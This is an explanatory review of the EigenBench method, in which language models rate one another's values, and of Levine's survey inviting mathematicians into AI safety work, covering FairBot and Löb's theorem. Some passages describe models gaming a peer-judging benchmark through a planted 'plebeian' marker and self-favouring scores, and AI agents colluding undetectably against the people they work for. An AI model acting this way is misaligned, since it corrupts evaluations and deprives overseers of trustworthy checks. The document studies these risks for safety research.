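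Noise may largely explain this result, which looks even better for EigenBench. Each model probably gave several thousand verdicts, so random error affects its numbers much less than a person's, and the distance between two people includes errors from both. The measure also favors judges with weak preferences, since a judge who trusted all eight models equally would be in the middle of a group that disagrees. The people did disagree. When EigenBench fitted lenses to everyone together, the human lenses pointed in such different directions that their average was close to zero, which in the fitted model means no preference. The check makes it less likely that the models' idea of kindness is alien to people, but with only seven judges it cannot establish much more.

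The second check used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that have correct answers. Fifteen models answered the questions and judged one another's choices without seeing the answer key. The resulting ranking differed from the true one in 12 of the 105 pairs of models. A random ranking would come that close about once in 200,000 tries.

A random ranking is a weak baseline, though, and the method's accuracy was uneven. It put the four weakest models in the right order. Of the 12 pairs it ordered wrongly, 11 were among the nine strongest models. Those nine form 36 pairs, and random guessing would get 18 of them wrong on average. The method ranked Kimi K2 eighth, though its true score placed it third.

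Applying this result to values raises a more basic difficulty. On a science question, agreement among models is a sign of accuracy because models that get the answer wrong often make different mistakes. Nobody knows whether the same is true of questions about kindness, where models trained on similar texts could easily make the same mistakes.

### Is a kinder model a better judge?

The weighting is based on the premise that a model that fits the constitution better is also a better judge of others. The slides call this the key insight, but Chang and colleagues qualify it in a footnote to the paper, saying that kind models are probably better at judging kindness, while plainspoken models may be no better at judging plainspokenness. The same doubt applies to two of their own constitutions, because a person need not be conservative to recognize a conservative argument, and opponents of a doctrine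 sometimes know it very well.

Neither the human check nor the GPQA check tests this premise, because neither compares the weighted scores with a plain average. On GPQA the weighting probably made little difference, because the most trusted model had only about 1.6 times the weight of the least trusted. In the main kindness test the ratio was still less than 2. So the good GPQA result is evidence that models can judge one another, but it gives little support for giving the better ones more weight.

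The weighting can also amplify a model's bias toward its own answers. In the two-model example, if the first model starts scoring its own answers more generously and its row changes from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.9, 0.1), its plain average rises from 0.55 to 0.65. Its weighted score rises further, from 0.571 to 0.8, because the inflated scores it gives itself now count for more. Judges do not see the models' names, which makes deliberate favouritism difficult, but they could still favour answers written in their own style.

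The researchers also tried a cruder form of cheating. They told some copies of GPT 4.1 Mini to use the word "plebeian" in their answers and to favour any answer that contained it. They named this the greenbeard effect, after the idea in evolutionary biology of a gene that gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others who have it. As the number of cheats rose from one to five, their scores climbed rapidly. The scores of the three honest participants hardly changed relative to one another, even when the cheats were in the majority. But the cheats did not always follow their instructions, and the researchers expect that more obedient ones would dominate the ranking once they outnumbered the rest. A public leaderboard would therefore need some control over who can judge.

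They are building ValueArena, a public site for EigenBench rankings. They also want to make the method cheaper, since every comparison takes five calls to a language model: two for answers, two for comments and one for a verdict.

### Average behaviour

EigenBench measures how a model behaves on average. A model that was kind in 999 scenarios and dangerous in one could easily outscore a model that was a little curt in all of them. Much of AI safety research is about rare, dangerous failures, such as a model giving harmful help after a user tricks it, or scheming to manipulate its own training. A high EigenBench score is almost no evidence that a model will avoid either.

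The paper acknowledges this limit and says that both kinds of research matter. It argues that average behaviour has had too little attention, and that it will matter more when many AI agents deal with one another, since the outcome then depends on how each of them ordinarily acts. This is a reasonable defence of the project, but it makes the choice of ordinary situations important, and the scores are more sensitive to that choice than the paper's phrase "relatively consistent" suggests. In a test with five models, Grok 4 scored 1468 for kindness on the Reddit questions and 1559 on prompts that volunteers had written for a chat assistant, while Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 1530 to 1460. The order of the two models was therefore reversed on the assistant prompts, which are closer to how people use these models.

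## The appeal to mathematicians

Levine's survey *Math for AI Safety: An Invitation for Mathematicians*, dated 13 September 2026, makes the case for AI safety to mathematicians in general. It covers logic, probability, algebra, analysis and geometry in turn, so readers can go straight to the field they know. Each part explains at least one theorem and ends with one or more open problems, which Levine says a working mathematician can attempt with no experience of AI safety.

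### Stances, worries and aims

Levine distinguishes three attitudes to capable AI. The artisanal mathematician treats mathematics as something people do for people, and values a proof for its beauty and the understanding it gives. The industrial mathematician uses AI to find proofs and often to check them by computer. The civic mathematician chooses problems for the good their answers might do outside mathematics. Applied mathematicians also work on outside problems, but Levine wants the civic mathematician to ask first whether solving a given problem would benefit humanity. One person can hold all three attitudes, and Levine calls the survey civic in orientation and industrial in method.

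William Thurston argued in 1994 that the mathematical profession exists to advance human understanding of mathematics. Levine replies that this understanding has effects far beyond the profession, because former students use their teachers' theorems and definitions to build AI. He made a similar point in the 2023 talk on teaching.

Levine dwells on the danger of gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name. In this scenario people lose influence bit by bit, without a sudden takeover. One cause is competition, which pushes people to delegate to technology they do not understand, as when a trading bot outperforms human traders and its creators cannot explain why. Another is the replacement of people within institutions. Companies, armies and states have stayed roughly in line with human interests partly because they consist of humans, and their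 goals may drift once AI agents do most of the work.

The argument comes from Kulveit and colleagues, but Levine himself judges this to be one of the most alarming risks and claims that preventing harm from AI is partly a mathematical problem. Mathematics seems better suited to addressing the lack of understanding than the competition, since a firm that understood its trading bot perfectly would still have a reason to use it. Levine concedes part of this point by treating what AI should do and who decides as questions for philosophy, ethics, economics and politics.

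Levine proposes three aims for AI systems:

- A legible system is one whose internal representation of concepts researchers can understand. At present they rely heavily on the text a model writes while it reasons, and Levine reports that newer models can increasingly reason without it.
- A steerable system changes its behaviour predictably when developers or users make a simple adjustment while it is running. Levine describes the current technique, which alters the numbers inside the network, as often brittle.
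- A cooperative system interacts with people and other AI systems in ways that turn out well for humanity. This depends on the whole society of humans and machines, so nobody can test for it in one system alone.

Levine chose dry terms because he believed mathematicians could, with great effort, define and measure them. The survey reports that many safety researchers think such terms miss something essential and turn to words like "love" and "soul". In a footnote, Levine asks whether engineering a soul is any more hubristic than building superhuman minds, and suggests that the safest path may be not to build such minds until there is a sound science of AI. He reports that a bill to ban superintelligence was before the UK House of Commons and that another had been announced in the US Congress, but does not endorse either.

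According to Levine, mathematicians can contribute most early in building an AI system, when someone has to define the desired behaviour and decide how to measure it. His example is a tool that proves inequalities. If the desired behaviour is badly defined, the tool might give a correct proof of a weaker statement than the user wanted. It might also score well only because the benchmark is full of short, routine problems, which is a fault in the measurement. Similarly, if the makers of a content recommender leave "benefit to users" undefined and measure time spent on the platform, material that makes people angry or addicted can score well.

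### FairBot and Löb's theorem

The survey's simplest case of cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The standard prediction for a single game is therefore that both will defect. Levine considers what changes if the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before they move.

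A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No defector can exploit it, but one extra space in the opponent's code is enough to make it defect. A more flexible program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. It looks for the proof in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

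FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues proved in 2014 that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is puzzling because each program's search seems to depend on the other's succeeding first, and neither program has an instruction to take a "leap of faith". Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety, discusses the puzzle in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

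The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Every proof in PA has a code number, so PA can express statements about its own proofs. Write □φ for the sentence "PA has a proof of φ". Löb's theorem is:

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If PA has a proof of φ, each FairBot will eventually find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes φ true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA using the code of the two programs, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ itself. Each program therefore finds the proof it is searching for, and both cooperate.

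Löb's theorem has a short proof, though the theorem can look like a trick. The proof uses a sentence ψ that amounts to "if PA proves this sentence, then φ". Suppose that PA proves ψ. Then PA can verify that it does, and combining this with ψ proves φ. By the theorem's hypothesis, if PA proves φ then φ holds, so φ holds. PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if PA proves ψ, then φ", which amounts to ψ. PA therefore proves ψ without the initial assumption, and since it can verify this too, it proves φ.

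FairBot is also safe from exploitation. As long as PA proves only true statements about what the programs do, FairBot never finds a proof that a defector will cooperate, so it never cooperates with one.

### How long must the search be?

FairBot as described might search forever. Critch's version, FairBot_k, considers only proofs of length at most k, and two copies cooperate once k is large enough. MAIS-01, the first of the survey's eight numbered problems, concerns how large k must be. Suppose a formal system has a proof of □P → P that is k symbols long. The problem is to find how many symbols the shortest proof of P can require, in terms of k and the length of P. Levine says that with an explicit polynomial bound for one standard system, a programmer would know how much searching is enough, not only that some amount is. He suggests starting with a weak formal system and two particular programs,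 and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues laid part of the groundwork in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026). They proved, for a specific system based on PA, that two copies of a program like FairBot_k cooperate for all large enough k. They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

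If a statement has a short proof, of length ℓ, the system must be able to prove that this proof exists, and the second proof must not be too long. Earlier work had assumed that the second proof's length grows only in proportion to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues proved a much weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it was enough. This step took 96,000 of their roughly 159,000 lines of Lean, most of which AI agents wrote. Levine wants the value of the threshold for k, but the result establishes only that a threshold exists.

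Levine warns that AI agents that can read one another might collude against the people they work for, who might be unable to detect it. Duclaux and colleagues model this collusion as mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their experiments, programs that knew more about one another cooperated more. A designer who wants agents to check each other's work may therefore want to limit what the agents can learn about each other.

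The survey's probability problem, MAIS-02, is to find how many experiments it takes to work out an agent's model of the world from its behaviour. The three algebra problems are about which concepts and algorithms a network learns and when researchers can recover them. The three problems in analysis and geometry are about which solution a network learns when many fit the training data.

### Writing with AI

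Levine wrote the survey with AI systems and describes the process at its end. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 read and summarized about 100 AI safety papers. Levine supplied the structure and wrote parts of the introduction. Opus then drafted each section in Levine's voice, using its summaries and samples of Levine's writing, and Levine edited the drafts extensively. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI helped polish later versions.

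One night in July 2026, while Levine slept, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced about 200 pages of open problems. Levine asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol to check whether the problems were really open, well posed and plausibly relevant to AI safety. Those that passed became the starting list for MAIS (Math for AI Safety), Levine's public repository.

According to Levine, the audit of an early form of MAIS-01 also exposed a gap in Critch's proof of the bounded version of Löb's theorem, which had been in print since 2019. Sol noticed the gap and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on X on 28 July.

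This is good evidence that Sol could follow a difficult argument closely, because the theorem's author acted on the finding. It is weaker evidence about the problem list, because relevance to safety is a matter of judgment, and one model's approval of problems written by another does not settle it. Levine does not report how many problems failed the audit or how many of Sol's verdicts a person reviewed.

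Levine announced MAIS on the day the repository opened, in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Another participant mentions that Jacob Tsimerman had just won a Fields Medal, so the announcement came soon after the July 2026 awards. Levine described more than 100 pages of problems in eight research agendas and asked for advice on improving them. The repository also holds unpublished manuscripts, and readers can submit solutions, corrections and new problems.

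It is unclear how many problems MAIS now contains, how many solutions people have submitted, or who besides Levine maintains it. Some submissions had probably arrived by September, because Levine mentions verdicts on them in the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, a separate collection of Lean proofs that Mario Brčić maintains.

Levine does not appear to hold a post at an AI safety organization. The survey lists several institutes for newcomers to consider but gives Cornell as Levine's only affiliation. At Cornell, Levine and Chuwen Wang mentor a student project called "Measuring AI motivations". On a closely related subject, Levine says in the survey that a theory predicting an AI system's goals from its training would be an important advance.

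### Can mathematicians help?

The LessWrong discussion began with a mathematician's worry that colleagues were leaving for AI companies without having thought about the risk of human extinction. Several participants doubted that mathematical problems were the right thing to offer these colleagues. They were criticizing the general strategy rather than Levine's survey.

One participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* thought that many of the problems were ill-defined or too hard. Programs are so varied that it is difficult to prove anything general about them. Other problems depend on notions that nobody has defined precisely, such as what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. The participant thought progress was possible, but said someone would first have to make the problems tractable while keeping them relevant to AI, and a working mathematician agreed.

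Levine responds in the survey by attaching small, precise first cases to many of the problems. MAIS-08, for example, starts from an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent turned out to have learned to go right rather than to reach the coin. Levine reduces the game to one dimension and puts the coin at a random position in a small fraction of the training episodes. The problem is to calculate the probability that a simple network still learns to go right, which is open even for a network of width two.

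Ordinary mathematical ideas can also solve small problems of this kind. Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open what happens when a program that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation meets one that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for their formal system with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. Since the first never cooperates with a defector, it defects and the second cooperates.

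These examples are a good answer to the complaint about vagueness and a partial answer to the complaint about difficulty. They do not show that the results will matter for large AI systems. A network of width two may behave quite differently from a language model, and no commercial AI agent chooses its moves by searching for proofs in Peano arithmetic.

A participant who had been away from the field for a couple of years was more pessimistic, arguing that newcomers can't feasibly be directed to the parts of the problem that matter, because those parts require people to tolerate unresolved foundational questions for years. Another recalled that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had tried to divide alignment into pieces for mathematicians in about 2012–14, and later mostly gave up on finishing its technical programme in time. A list of precise problems does little to meet this objection,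 since whoever writes the list has already made most of the foundational choices. MAIS-07 is a partial exception, because the task is to measure simplicity at stages of training where the usual definition breaks down, which includes finding the right definition.

Tsimerman thinks mathematicians are suited to the foundational work too. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he says that nobody yet has the right ideas for making superintelligence safe, and that mathematicians are comfortable working without knowing the answers. He co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which begins its first full research semester in the San Francisco Bay Area in January 2027. It plans to bring people together in seminars and working groups and teach them the existing theories quickly. That seems a better way to pass on problems that are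 hard to state than a public list, though MAISI has no results yet. In November, Tsimerman (2026) again argued in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* that mathematics is critical to understanding a technology's theoretical foundation.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Timothy Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematicians have suitable training. He has joined MAISI's scientific advisory panel, though he says that he is not an expert and joined because he does not know how worried to be. He also reports Tsimerman's view that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better theory, especially in the short term. The case for doing the mathematics anyway is that if it lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1%, it would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

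That calculation assumes the work does no harm. But a theory of how training selects a solution could also help companies train stronger models, and one participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that mathematics had so far mainly made the situation worse by increasing AI's capabilities. The person who started the discussion regarded recruitment to alignment research as a "stretch goal". They thought persuading academics not to join the leading AI companies would be much easier, and said private conversations had already convinced about 20 people they knew that the chance of catastrophe was above 5%.

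Other mathematicians want closer ties with the companies. In October 2026, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships between universities, industry and government, with AI safety as one of their purposes. Levine's invitation is compatible with either course, since a mathematician can work on the MAIS problems from a university post, as he does.
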